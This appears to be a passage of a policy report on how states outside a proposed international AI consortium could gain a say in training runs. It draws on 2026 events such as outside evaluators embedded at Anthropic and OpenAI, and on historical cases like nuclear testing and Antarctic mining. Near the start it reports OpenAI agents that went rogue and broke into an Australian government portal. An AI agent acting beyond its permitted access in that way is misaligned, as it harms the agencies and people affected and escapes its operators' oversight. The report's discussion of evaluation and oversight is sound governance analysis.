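OpenAI attributed the delay between discovering the breach and notifying Australia to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. EU law requires many leaks of personal data to be reported to regulators within 72 hours of discovery. If OpenAI had been required to notify affected states by the same deadline, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, and could have closed the portal sooner. A named contact in each government would have shortened the nine days the news then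 took to reach the prime minister's office.

The duty to notify would not have helped during the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach. It found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI said it was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for similar incidents. No outside government could do that search itself, so a duty to notify needs a duty to monitor alongside it, because a developer could otherwise have less to report by searching less.

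Kwon also told the inquiry that OpenAI should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information. The company has now notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

Other states may not find out when only the affected state is told. The Services Australia official handling the case planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, because his team was still investigating. Another country with a similar portal would have learned nothing. A consortium could tell the affected government first and send every other government a short summary within days.

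Notice before the run would have been harder to arrange. The Espoo Convention's system of notifying neighbours works for a power station because the station's site is known. OpenAI had no obvious reason to expect that a question about medical spending would lead to a break-in at an Australian agency. Notice of a large training run would have to go to every state, because nobody could say in advance which were at risk.

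### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the same kind of access as employees. Both companies had begun doing so by the end of November, but on very different terms.

Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The most detailed reported terms are for Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes Apollo's access as limited to agreed claims, models and periods.

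| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
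| If they disagree | METR can publicly question a redaction | Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |

Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI authorises, and it cannot publish what they say unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the four agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. He points out that none of the assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This omission is serious for anyone who wants to copy the arrangement, because the promises in a consortium's safety policy may be an outsider's main protection against it.

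Anthropic's other partnerships are weaker than its partnership with METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

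Even an evaluator with good access may be unable to publish its evidence. In November METR released a separate study, begun before the pledge, which found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had redacted a lot, and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. A consortium could defend redactions on the same grounds, and would sometimes be right to.

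Other states receive only what the public receives. The reported terms do not entitle foreign governments to the unredacted findings, to notice of a training run, or to a say in the choice of evaluators, which the companies make.

The United States and China also announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. A direct line could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. But the channel connects only those two, so a third state would depend on one of them to pass on a warning. Either might prefer not to pass it on if the accident was its own, or if the warning revealed what it could detect. A consortium could easily add the other governments to such a channel, at least for warnings that contained no technical details.

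### What an observer would need

The evidence from 2026 supports fairly specific requests by non-members. They could ask, for example, that six regional groups of non-members each choose one expert. Members could reject a candidate on security grounds, but the group would choose the replacement.

| Right | What it would include | What it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | All tests of the latest model for dangerous abilities and hidden aims, including failed and abandoned tests | The project reporting only its best results |
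| The safety case | The project's full argument that the run is safe enough, with its assumptions and the evidence that would make it stop | A vague promise to manage the risk |
| Notice before the run | Planned size, start date and safeguards, sixty days ahead and again after any major change | Observers learning of a run once it is under way |
| Cleared experts | Permanent access on site, the ability to query models, and private interviews with staff of their choice | The project choosing whom they hear |
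| Published dissent | A statement that the members must answer in writing before they vote | Members ignoring an objection that nobody else has seen |

The other four rights would have much less effect without the right to dissent, because the consortium could listen to its observers and then ignore them. The members should have to publish their answer to a dissent, except for details that would help a thief or a rival. If they redact part of the dissent, the expert should be able to say so and explain whether the missing part matters, as METR can at Anthropic.

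Secrecy is the strongest objection. According to Reuters, information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to assessing a model's risks, so no rule can neatly separate what observers need from what the project must protect. An expert who is not allowed to see a system's architecture might be unable to judge whether its safeguards will still work at a larger scale. The project could show the six experts such material in a secure room and let them take away only their conclusions, but the governments that chose them would then have to trust those conclusions without being able to check the reasoning.

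Giving more people access also creates more chances for theft. The model weights would be the most valuable target, but the experts do not need a copy of them. They can send questions to a model on the project's own computers, with a record kept of everything they ask. Knowledge of training methods is harder to protect because the experts can remember it after they leave. Six people would add little risk to a project with thousands of staff if the vetting were equally strict, but a hostile government would know exactly whom to approach. The project could reduce the risk by barring candidates from states that had tried to steal its technology, although members might be tempted to make that accusation against their critics.

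Lack of time limits what observers can do, even when nobody hides anything from them. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is due to last four months, and Transluce, another of OpenAI's evaluators, has about six weeks. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. If an outside team arrived only when the project gave notice, it might still be learning how the systems worked when a three-month run ended. Permanent experts would already know the previous model and could concentrate on what had changed.

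During a training run, there may be no time to write a dissent and argue about redactions. The charter could let any two of the six experts send every government a warning in fixed wording. They would report that they had seen signs of serious danger, state whether the project had paused, and say when they would report again. The message would need no approval because it would contain nothing worth stealing. Requiring two experts would make false alarms less likely and would stop a single government from using its own expert to cause a panic. The warning would not stop the run, but governments could start protecting hospitals, power grids and other critical systems before the members had finished confirming the facts.

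## The case against a separate voice for non-members

Some supporters of a consortium would give non-members no separate voice. They believe that governments will agree only to a small club, or that non-members should join instead. Some opponents of a consortium also reject a separate voice, because they do not want non-members to help approve training runs that they think nobody should start.

### A small club as the only feasible one

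In August 1962 the United States passed a law committing it to a global satellite system, and within a month it had decided to keep the United Nations and developing states out of the negotiations. Forethought gives several reasons. The United States feared that the Soviet Union, which had little need for an international system, would use UN talks to delay the project. The United States also wanted weighted votes, while developing states were likely to insist on one vote each. It expected most resistance to come from European governments protecting their colonial cable and radio networks, and preferred to deal with them directly. It assumed that developing states would accept its terms later.

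The smaller group worked quickly. The founders held an exploratory meeting in Rome in February 1964 and signed the temporary rules that August. The wider negotiations on permanent rules opened in February 1969 and produced a text in May 1971, which took effect in February 1973. The number of delegations explains only part of the difference, because the first agreement had postponed the hardest questions. Even so, the founders of an AI consortium may not be able to wait four years.

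MacAskill applies the same reasoning to AI. He thinks a UN-led project would be more legitimate but less feasible, so his proposal starts with nine founding members. According to Forethought's study of Intelsat, a small group would also face fewer export controls when sharing sensitive technology.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would give even close allies little formal power. His *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* considers having the US-led partnership decide by consensus, by one vote per state, or by votes that partly reflect funding. He thinks all three risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks Washington would more likely notify and consult its allies, then decide for itself. The allies could still withdraw their money and resources, so the project would have to keep most of them reasonably content. States outside the partnership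 would lack that leverage because they would have no contribution to withdraw.

Belfield's own ranking is a good reply to the feasibility argument. He compares the allied partnership with a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. The partnership comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. If feasibility alone decided the choice, there would be no consortium. Belfield accepts a less feasible project because he thinks it would be better, and giving outsiders a voice could also be better despite being less feasible.

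How difficult it is to give non-members a voice depends on the form that voice takes. A worldwide negotiation is slow because so many governments must accept the text, but nine founders could write a right to advance notice into their own charter without inviting anyone else to the talks. The feasibility argument is therefore convincing against a treaty among 193 states, and probably against a veto, which Washington would likely refuse, but it is much less convincing against admitting observers.

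### What the club offers outsiders

The history of Intelsat also suggests that a club may serve outsiders fairly well without consulting them. AT&T had planned a satellite network that would mainly have carried traffic between the United States and Europe and would have needed expensive ground stations. The US government successfully pushed for geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on Earth and need much simpler stations. It did so partly because it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence in developing countries. These countries got a more suitable system although they had no part in the original negotiations.

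An AI consortium might want to win over other states in the same way. MacAskill would offer non-members in good standing access to models, a share of the profits and promises to respect their sovereignty. Belfield would offer them less. Users in participating countries would have access to the model, while other states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI.

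Access to models gives a state a reason to welcome the next training run but no influence over it. Promises to respect sovereignty protect non-members from members who would use AI to dominate them, but members could keep those promises and still cause an accident.

Profit shares could affect a scaling decision by reducing what members gain from going ahead. In the earlier example, members stood to gain 10 but would lose 100 in a catastrophe, while outsiders stood to gain 2 but would lose 300. The table shows the probability of catastrophe above which each side would want to stop if members gave away part of their gain.

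| Share of members' gain given to outsiders | Members want to stop above | Outsiders want to stop above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 40% | 6% | 2% |
| 70% | 3% | 3% |

At 70 per cent, both sides would stop at 3 per cent, which is also the right point for the world. In principle, then, members could do without outsiders' votes if they divided the benefits in proportion to the possible losses. But MacAskill reserves only 10 per cent of the equity for states in good standing, which would barely change the members' decision. Much of the gain might also be military or political power, which members could not share as easily as money.

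Belfield also suggests that the project could tell rival states when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use, and could show them redacted risk assessments. This would reassure them that the United States was not secretly preparing a surprise attack. Observers would want similar notice, but Belfield's version is intended for adversaries that might otherwise resort to force, so a peaceful state that could not threaten the project might receive none.

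### Open membership

Hausenloy and colleagues would rather have outsiders join. Powerful states, such as the United States and China, could lead MAGIC with an initial coalition, but the founders would have to promise early and credibly that all other nations could take part. As members, states that would otherwise be sidelined in a technology race could influence the direction of AI. It also seems fair to expect outsiders to join, because members give up the right to train frontier systems themselves, and a state that keeps this right has a weaker claim to a say in what the others do.

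The researchers admit that inclusion may conflict with security. They propose that many states join the ban on other frontier training but only a few take part in the most advanced research. The project would choose its scientists for their expertise after checking for security risks and conflicts of interest, and would seek international representation where possible. The researchers expect states to join even without access to the research, because membership would bring economic benefits and greater safety.

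A state that joins five years after the founding may believe that the limits on training are too loose. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the ban should start at 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the limit in Forethought's draft. They do not specify who would lower this limit over time, or by what vote. They also do not specify who would judge whether MAGIC's own systems were safe enough for it to build more capable ones.

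They think the consortium could grow out of national bans in the United States and a few other countries. In that case, the founders would have set the first threshold long before a new member joined. Without access to the advanced research, the new member might lack the evidence to show that the threshold was too high. It could threaten to leave, but losing access to advanced chips could hurt it far more than its departure would hurt the other members.

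Late joiners might do better as a group. If 40 founders and 80 later members had one vote each, and changing the threshold took two-thirds of the votes, the later members could change it alone if they all agreed. If votes followed investment, as they largely did at Intelsat, the same 80 states might be powerless.

The charter could give late joiners more influence by making the threshold expire every two years. A stricter limit would then apply until the whole membership approved a new threshold, so founders who wanted to keep the looser limit would need the newcomers' votes. Without a provision like this, MAGIC's promise guarantees a state membership but not a say over thresholds.

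### Limits first

People who want to halt frontier AI development have a different objection. If outsiders help review a training run, the consortium can present the run as accepted by the world, even if it is far too dangerous. They think governments should first agree to limit frontier AI everywhere and decide later whether to permit a joint project.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such an agreement might end. In its example, the members of NATO and China cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. They raise the cap only after meeting a "relaxation condition", such as progress in safety research or approval by an expert council.

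Another possible condition for ending the agreement is a joint project. Finke cites a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues that would require, among other things, a cautious and globally monitored development project. Finke thinks a single project could spend more on safety and relieve the pressure to race. But he points out that it would reduce the danger only indirectly, since it would still need rules for when to restrict its own work. It could also become powerful compared with any one of the states that created it.

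Finke recommends an initial period of five years, during which a new organisation would draft the relaxation conditions. The signatories would then have to agree on them. If they did not, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

This would give outsiders a say in the decision to lift the limits rather than in individual training runs. Under Forethought's draft, the United States could start a run alone. Finke's example has 33 signatories, so Iceland and Albania would also have to accept the conditions. The other 160 UN members would have a say only if they signed too, and Finke expects the original signatories to press them to sign. Signing would give them influence over whether a joint project could begin, even if they didn't invest in it or see its secrets.

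How much a refusal achieves depends on what happens when governments disagree.

| Arrangement | What happens if governments disagree | What a cautious state must do |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's draft | The United States can start the run | Persuade the United States |
| Finke's five-year agreement | The limits may end | Sign, then win support for an extension |
| Limits with no end date | The limits stay | Sign, then refuse to lift them |

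Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to resume scaling could reject both the conditions and the extension, and the limits might then lapse. An agreement with no end date would give cautious states much more power, but it would bring back the holdout problem. It would also be harder to negotiate, because governments prefer treaties that leave them a way out. Finke also suggests that a chosen subset of signatories could approve the next phase if unanimity seemed unlikely, but that subset might not include the smaller states.

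A limit on computing power would also leave some of the danger in place. Finke acknowledges that better data and algorithms would continue to improve AI systems below the cap. He would also let signatories withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, because a non-signatory might catch up. He chose four months partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. The limits could therefore collapse within months, whatever a cautious signatory had refused to approve.

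The worry about false legitimacy is most serious for weak forms of voice. A consortium could invite observers, ignore them and still advertise their presence. But if outsiders could block a run, their decision to let it proceed would be much closer to real consent. Observers who could not block a run could protect themselves by leaving if members refused to let them publish a dissent.

### Bargaining power

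A government without formal rights can still influence a scaling decision if the members need something it controls. In terms of the earlier inequality, it can raise C, the cost of overriding outsiders.

| Source of power | Who has it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking equipment | Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | The United States might stockpile chips or build its own industry |
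| Researchers and electricity | Britain and Canada for researchers; Canada, France and Scandinavia for electricity | The project might find both elsewhere |
| Access to markets | The European Union and other large economies | A ban would also deprive their own people of the technology |
| Threats of force or sabotage | China, Russia and other strong military powers | The threat might start a conflict or not be believed |

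Belfield thinks America's allies could combine the first two sources of power in a rival project if the United States tried to exclude them. He regards this as very much a second-best option, and doubts that the East Asian allies could do without American protection from China. But the threat might still be useful to the allies, because losing their resources would slow a US project relative to China.

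A chip supplier has the most influence before the consortium has enough chips. Forethought expects this influence to decline if the United States develops a domestic chip industry or acquires all the chips it needs for AGI. A supplier might therefore get good terms in the founding treaty but have little influence left when a dangerous training run came up years later. Its influence could return, though, if each run needed newer chips.

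Suppliers could also make their influence last longer. Belfield describes chips that would begin a training run only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic keys, which he likens to distributing a veto. If Taiwan and the Netherlands held two of the keys, the consortium would need their approval even after it had paid for the chips. Engineers would first have to develop this hardware without making the chips too expensive or slow.

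Military threats are a more dangerous substitute for a voice. Belfield argues that a rival with no hope of winning the race could accept American dominance, negotiate, or turn to coercion, such as cyberattacks, blockades or military strikes. The consortium would have good reason to consult such a state. Forethought likewise suggests sharing benefits with non-members, especially those with nuclear weapons, so that members do not become overwhelmingly dominant over them. But if the consortium consulted only states that could threaten it, other states would have a reason to acquire that ability.

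Most states have none of these kinds of power. Hausenloy and colleagues note that individual developing countries already struggle to restrain global technology companies. In the 1960s such countries had at least one useful vote, because the satellite system needed radio frequencies and every state had an equal vote in the international body that reserved them. AI development needs chips and electricity, but no such body allocates them.

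Bargaining power is a poor guide to who faces the risk. The Netherlands, with about 18 million people, could withhold the machines needed to make chips for a future training run. Africa's governments represent about 1.5 billion people between them, but most have nothing comparable to withhold. Several of the states with power over chips would already have votes as founders under MacAskill's draft.

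### OpenAI's proposed body

On 13 May 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters in Washington that the company would support a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. Bloomberg's account of the briefing, reprinted in Claims Journal as *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), gives few details. The body could resemble the IAEA, and governments might create it by linking the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with other countries' AI safety institutes. Lehane said countries around the world could "potentially participate".

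The account does not mention votes, a right to see test results or joint development. Other states might help write safety standards, and their institutes might learn from the American one. But the IAEA does not decide whether a country may build a reactor, and a similar body for AI would presumably leave scaling decisions to the companies and their governments.

Altman gave more detail in a July *Financial Times* article. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he proposed a forum that would set standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules". The analysis could be valuable to a government with few experts of its own. But to get access to the technology, that government might have to follow rules that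 others had written, much like a late joiner to MAGIC. Altman also wrote that everyone should be able to decide how best to use the technology, which is different from deciding whether to build it.

OpenAI addressed scaling decisions more directly in September, when Lehane (2026) promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. He wanted governments to set shared safety standards for this purpose. If every state helped set them, even states outside a consortium could influence which training runs went ahead. Lehane did not say which governments would take part or what would happen if they disagreed.

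On 21 September OpenAI called on the United States to lead an international coalition on AI standards (Ruberry, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, 2026). The next day President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any attempt to create a global scheme to control AI (The Journal, *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*). On 23 September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that governments should build their own expertise and cooperate mainly by sharing best practices (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). OpenAI can share its own technology and test results with other states, but it cannot give them a place in a body that the US government refuses to lead.

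## Do clubs heed outsiders when the activity is dangerous?

Peoples and governments with no vote, veto or observers publicly objected to US nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, French nuclear tests in Algeria and Polynesia, fishing with giant driftnets, and plans to mine Antarctica. Where the acting states cared most about the activity, objections did not stop it, though they sometimes led to better precautions or a change of site. Driftnet fishing and the mining plans largely ended, but the objectors had help from the United States, which threatened trade sanctions against the driftnet fleets, and from two members of the Antarctic club, which refused to accept its mining agreement.

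### US tests in the Marshall Islands

After the Second World War, the United States governed the Marshall Islands under UN supervision and tested nuclear weapons there, on Bikini and Enewetak atolls. On 1 March 1954 it exploded its largest bomb ever, code-named Bravo. The blast was far stronger than the bomb's designers had expected, and fallout reached Marshall Islanders and Japanese fishermen. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the accident caused outrage around the world and led to pressure for a test ban.

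Seven weeks later, the islanders sent the UN a complaint with 111 names, the *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954), which the United States Mission to the United Nations forwarded to Washington. They asked the United States to stop testing in the area immediately. If the tests were "absolutely necessary" for the world's well-being and had to happen there, they wanted the authorities to move people to safety first, teach them how to avoid radiation, and pay anyone who lost a home. People on Rongelap atoll had drunk contaminated water because they did not know it was dangerous. The signers offered to collect more names but said a ship would need three months to visit all the atolls.

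The petition went to the UN's Trusteeship Council, which supervised territories like the Marshall Islands. Half of its twelve members, including the United States, governed such territories. The State Department's Gerig recorded the votes in *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*. A Soviet proposal against the tests got one vote. India proposed asking the International Court of Justice whether the tests were legal, but the Council rejected that too. Nine members, including the United States, voted for a Belgian, French and British text that accepted further tests and called for precautions.

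The United States exploded three more bombs within four weeks of the petition. It held another 17 tests in the spring and summer of 1956, according to a US military history by Sturman, Berkhouse and colleagues, and 33 in 1958. In all, 53 of the 67 US tests in the Marshall Islands came after the islanders had asked for them to stop.

The request for precautions had more effect. In March 1956 the islanders' representatives repeated their petition in a letter reproduced in *Petitions of the Marshallese and Related Actions* (McCool, 1956). They complained that another test was coming, but acknowledged that the United States had met their request for precautions to some degree. For the 1956 tests, it planned a warning area with no inhabited islands, radiation monitors on 16 islands, and aircraft to track the radioactive clouds. It also used the petition's wording to justify further tests, telling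 the Council that they were "absolutely necessary". The Council approved the tests by nine votes, over the opposition of India, the Soviet Union, Burma and Syria.

It is hard to know how much of this caution the petition caused. American diplomats feared that a second accident would cost them the support of even their closest allies, so they had reason to be careful even without the petition. The precautions also depended on what the United States itself judged safe. It returned the people of Rongelap to their atoll in 1957, and they left again in 1985 because they feared the remaining contamination. The United States had moved the people of Bikini in 1946, and ten years later they still had no settlement compensating them for their land.

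The objections also affected the choice of a test site several years later. The nuclear powers had paused testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States prepared to follow. *Overseas Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1961) ranked Enewetak, in the Marshall Islands, as the best site militarily and Christmas Island, then under British control, as the second best. Secretary of State Dean Rusk nevertheless urged the Atomic Energy Commission to avoid the Marshall Islands in his *Letter from Rusk to Seaborg, October 29*. He expected a hostile debate at the UN and thought the International Court might order an immediate halt. He also wanted the islanders' goodwill, because they would eventually decide their own political future. According to Betts's *Nuclear Tests in the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands* (1961), officials had reached a similar view six days earlier,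 and one of them pointed out that the islanders now had good lawyers.

The N.Z. Press Association's *Pacific Test Area* reported that in April 1962 the commission marked off a test area 800 miles long around Christmas Island. The United States never tested in the Marshall Islands again. The old atolls were too small for the instruments scientists needed, according to Time's *The Atom Test Quest*, but politics also played a part. In 1961 Washington was still worried about the court case that India had failed to start in 1954. The United States responded by giving up one site, but it continued to test near other inhabited islands.

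### French tests in the Sahara

France planned to test its first nuclear weapon in Algeria, which it still ruled. At the UN in November 1959, Britain, Italy and Peru proposed a mild text. A critic quoted in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1052nd Meeting* (1959) objected that the text would endorse France's right to test until it joined some future agreement.

On 20 November the Assembly instead asked France to refrain from the tests. The UN General Assembly's *Question of French nuclear tests in the Sahara* (1959) records 51 votes in favour, 16 against and 15 abstentions. Canada, Denmark, Iceland and Norway voted for the request although they were France's NATO allies, while the United States and Britain voted against it. Algeria and Nigeria, which had much to fear from the fallout, could not vote because they were not yet independent.

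France exploded the bomb 85 days later, on 13 February 1960. South African History Online puts its yield at 60 to 70 kilotons, about four times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Conversation's *France struggled to relinquish Algeria as a nuclear test site, archives reveal* recounts that fallout reached Ghana and Nigeria, which surprised French officials.

In *Beyond the Cold War and decolonization*, the historian Chloë Mayoux (2026) describes how British atomic scientists assured Nigeria's prime minister, Abubakar Tafawa Balewa, that France's nuclear tests would be safe. Britain lacked precise information about France's plans, as Mayoux notes in a separate article, but wanted to stay on good terms with both France and Nigeria.

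African governments then tried to punish France diplomatically. Morocco cancelled a 1956 diplomatic pact, according to Time's *Foreign News After the Bomb*, and Nigeria expelled the French ambassador in January 1961, after a third test. France still held a fourth that April. Mayoux argues that Nigeria acted largely because it was competing with Ghana for influence in Africa. Balewa had privately told a British official that fallout had never alarmed him. Whatever the motive, losing an embassy mattered much less to France than losing its nuclear programme would have. The three existing nuclear powers could pause testing because they already had large arsenals, whereas France had to test before it could have one.

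France moved its Saharan tests underground in late 1961. When Algeria became independent the next year, a peace agreement let France keep using the sites for five years. Algeria's president, Ahmed Ben Bella, repeatedly asked for an end to atmospheric tests there. President Charles de Gaulle would not promise this, and according to The Conversation, French officers planned an atmospheric test for 1964, but it never took place. Ben Bella may have had more influence than the Assembly because France needed a working relationship with his government. But France was also building a new site in Polynesia, which it still controlled, and resumed atmospheric tests there in 1966.

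### The case against France at the International Court

On 9 May 1973, Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice, asking it to declare atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific unlawful. On 22 June the judges voted eight to six to tell France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on either country while the case continued. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and sent no lawyers. It held a series of tests that summer and another in 1974, and fallout from one of the 1974 tests drifted over Tahiti.

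In June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be ready to move its nuclear tests underground after that summer's series. The president and his ministers repeated the promise in public. In December the Court ruled, nine to six, that these statements were legally binding and that it therefore had nothing left to decide. Australia and New Zealand had secured an end to atmospheric testing within sixteen months, but they got no ruling on whether such tests were lawful.

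The lawsuit was only one source of pressure on France. New Zealand sent a frigate to the edge of the test zone, Australian unions boycotted French goods, and Peru broke off diplomatic relations. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing became president in May 1974 and may have wanted to end the dispute. Above all, France had held 13 underground tests in the Sahara by 1966, so it already had most of the knowledge it needed to test underground in the Pacific.

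The lawsuit probably affected the timing and form of the promise more than whether France would eventually change its method. The form still mattered, because France could no longer lawfully return to atmospheric tests if underground ones proved inconvenient. But it could continue testing underground, and did so in Polynesia until 1996. New Zealand tried to revive the case in 1995, but the Court refused because its earlier judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests.

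### Driftnets on the high seas

In the late 1980s, hundreds of Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese boats fished the Pacific with driftnets, which hang in the water like curtains and can be tens of kilometres long. Besides squid and tuna, the nets caught dolphins, seabirds and other animals. The main danger was to marine life and other countries' fisheries, so this case resembles AI less closely than nuclear testing does.

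Pacific island states depended on the tuna. In November 1989 they and their neighbours agreed on a treaty against driftnets in the South Pacific, which also let them close their ports to the boats. The next month, the UN General Assembly asked the fleets to leave the South Pacific by July 1991. It also recommended a moratorium on driftnet fishing across the high seas by mid-1992, except where states had shown that they could manage the fishing safely. Over the following two years, observers on Japanese boats collected evidence of what the nets caught. In December 1991 the Assembly dropped the exception and set a final deadline of 31 December 1992. It adopted both resolutions without a vote.

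The large Asian fleets mostly stopped on time, three years after the first resolution, although some boats continued illegally. Japan had left the South Pacific a year early, but it resisted a worldwide ban for longer before accepting one in November 1991.

The United States had backed the campaign with threats, partly to protect its own salmon. A 1987 law required the three Asian governments to accept monitoring of their fleets or risk a ban on their fish exports to the United States. In November 1992, a few weeks before the UN deadline, another law closed American ports to driftnet boats and provided for import bans against governments that did not stop them.

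Taiwan had no seat at the UN, but its fleet stopped too, which is easier to explain by fear of sanctions on its exports than by respect for the General Assembly's resolutions. Italian boats went on using illegally long driftnets in the Mediterranean for years. Environmental groups sued the US government for failing to act, and in 1996 a court ordered it to begin the sanctions procedure. Italy then agreed to a plan to replace the nets.

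The resolutions were still useful to the United States, because a ban on Japanese fish imports might have looked like ordinary protectionism if the Assembly had not given every country the same deadline. The island states also had some power, because foreign fleets wanted licences to fish in their waters.

### Mining in Antarctica

Of these cases, the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is the closest parallel to an AI consortium, because its members jointly governed a region in which most states had no say. The twelve original members had votes, and states that joined later received one only if they did substantial research in Antarctica. In 1982 the voting members began negotiating rules for mining there.

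Malaysia, which had not joined the Antarctic Treaty, argued that Antarctica belonged to all humanity, and in 1983 it got the UN General Assembly to take up the subject. The Assembly later asked the treaty's members to suspend their mining talks until every state could take part, and to exclude South Africa from their meetings because of apartheid. The members did neither, and most of them refused to take part in the Assembly's votes on these requests.

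From 1983 the members did open their meetings somewhat, admitting observers from states that had joined the treaty but had no vote. They gave votes to India and Brazil that year, and to China and Uruguay in 1985. This made the club more representative and left its critics with fewer powerful allies. Malaysia could not attend as an observer on these terms because it did not join the treaty until 2011.

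In June 1988 the members adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. No area could open unless every member of a new commission agreed. But the convention could not take effect without the states that claimed territory in Antarctica, and two of them, Australia and France, backed out. Australia announced in May 1989 that it would not sign, and France joined it in calling for a ban on mining. A supply ship had spilled fuel off the Antarctic coast that January, and the tanker *Exxon Valdez* had caused a much larger spill in Alaska in March. Environmental groups were campaigning hard in both countries, and some Australian ministers were worried about Australia's territorial claim.

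The remaining members negotiated a new agreement instead of continuing to press Australia and France to ratify the earlier one. In October 1991 they signed a ban on all mineral activity except scientific research. Until 2048, they can lift it only if every voting member agrees.

UN criticism kept the subject in public view, and by the end of 1989 the Assembly was also calling for a ban. But Malaysia had originally wanted all states to share control of the continent and any profits, and it got neither. Two members, Australia and France, stopped the convention by refusing the consent it needed. They acted mainly for their own reasons, and it is hard to find evidence that they would have acted differently if Malaysia had kept quiet.

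### What the objectors got

| Case | What they asked for | Where they asked | What the acting states did | Time taken | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tests, Marshall Islands | An end to tests, or precautions | Trusteeship Council | Took more precautions, held 53 more tests, later changed site | Two years for the precautions; about eight for the site | Fear of another accident; allies' opinion; the arms race |
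| French tests, Sahara | No tests | General Assembly | Tested anyway | First test after 85 days | Desire for a first bomb; the Algerian war |
| French tests, Polynesia | An end to atmospheric tests | International Court of Justice | Held two more series, then moved underground | 16 months | Boycotts; a new president; experience of underground testing |
| Driftnets | A worldwide moratorium | General Assembly | Mostly stopped | Three years | US trade sanctions; closed ports |
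| Antarctic mining | A part in the talks for every state; later, a ban | General Assembly | Admitted some observers, then banned mining | Eight years | Refusal by two members; oil spills; campaigners |

### An ally inside the club

The Antarctic case suggests that outsiders need a member on their side, but that member can stop an activity only if the others cannot proceed without its consent or resources. The Marshall Islanders had allies on the Trusteeship Council, but the Council decided by majority and those allies were outvoted. Four of France's NATO allies voted against the Saharan tests, but France did not need their permission.

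Forethought's draft treaty text would let the United States start a training run even if the other founders objected. To act as Australia did, another founder would have to withhold something the project needed, such as chipmaking equipment. If runs required unanimous approval, outsiders would need to persuade only one member government to block one. Members might then block runs for reasons unrelated to outsiders, but Australia and France also had partly domestic reasons, and the result was still a ban.

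### A powerful enforcer

The driftnet case is the best evidence that enforcement works. The fleets had resisted for years, but they stopped when continuing threatened their access to the American market. Even a government outside the UN complied. In the nuclear cases, no state could have threatened the United States in the same way, and it supported France against the General Assembly in 1959.

An AI consortium led by Washington would have the world's most capable enforcer among its members. Other powers could retaliate only by doing themselves considerable harm, whereas America's ban on driftnet fish would have cost American shoppers very little. Enforcement may therefore work well against a rival that trains illegally outside the consortium but give outsiders almost no protection from the consortium itself.

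### An activity the members could do without

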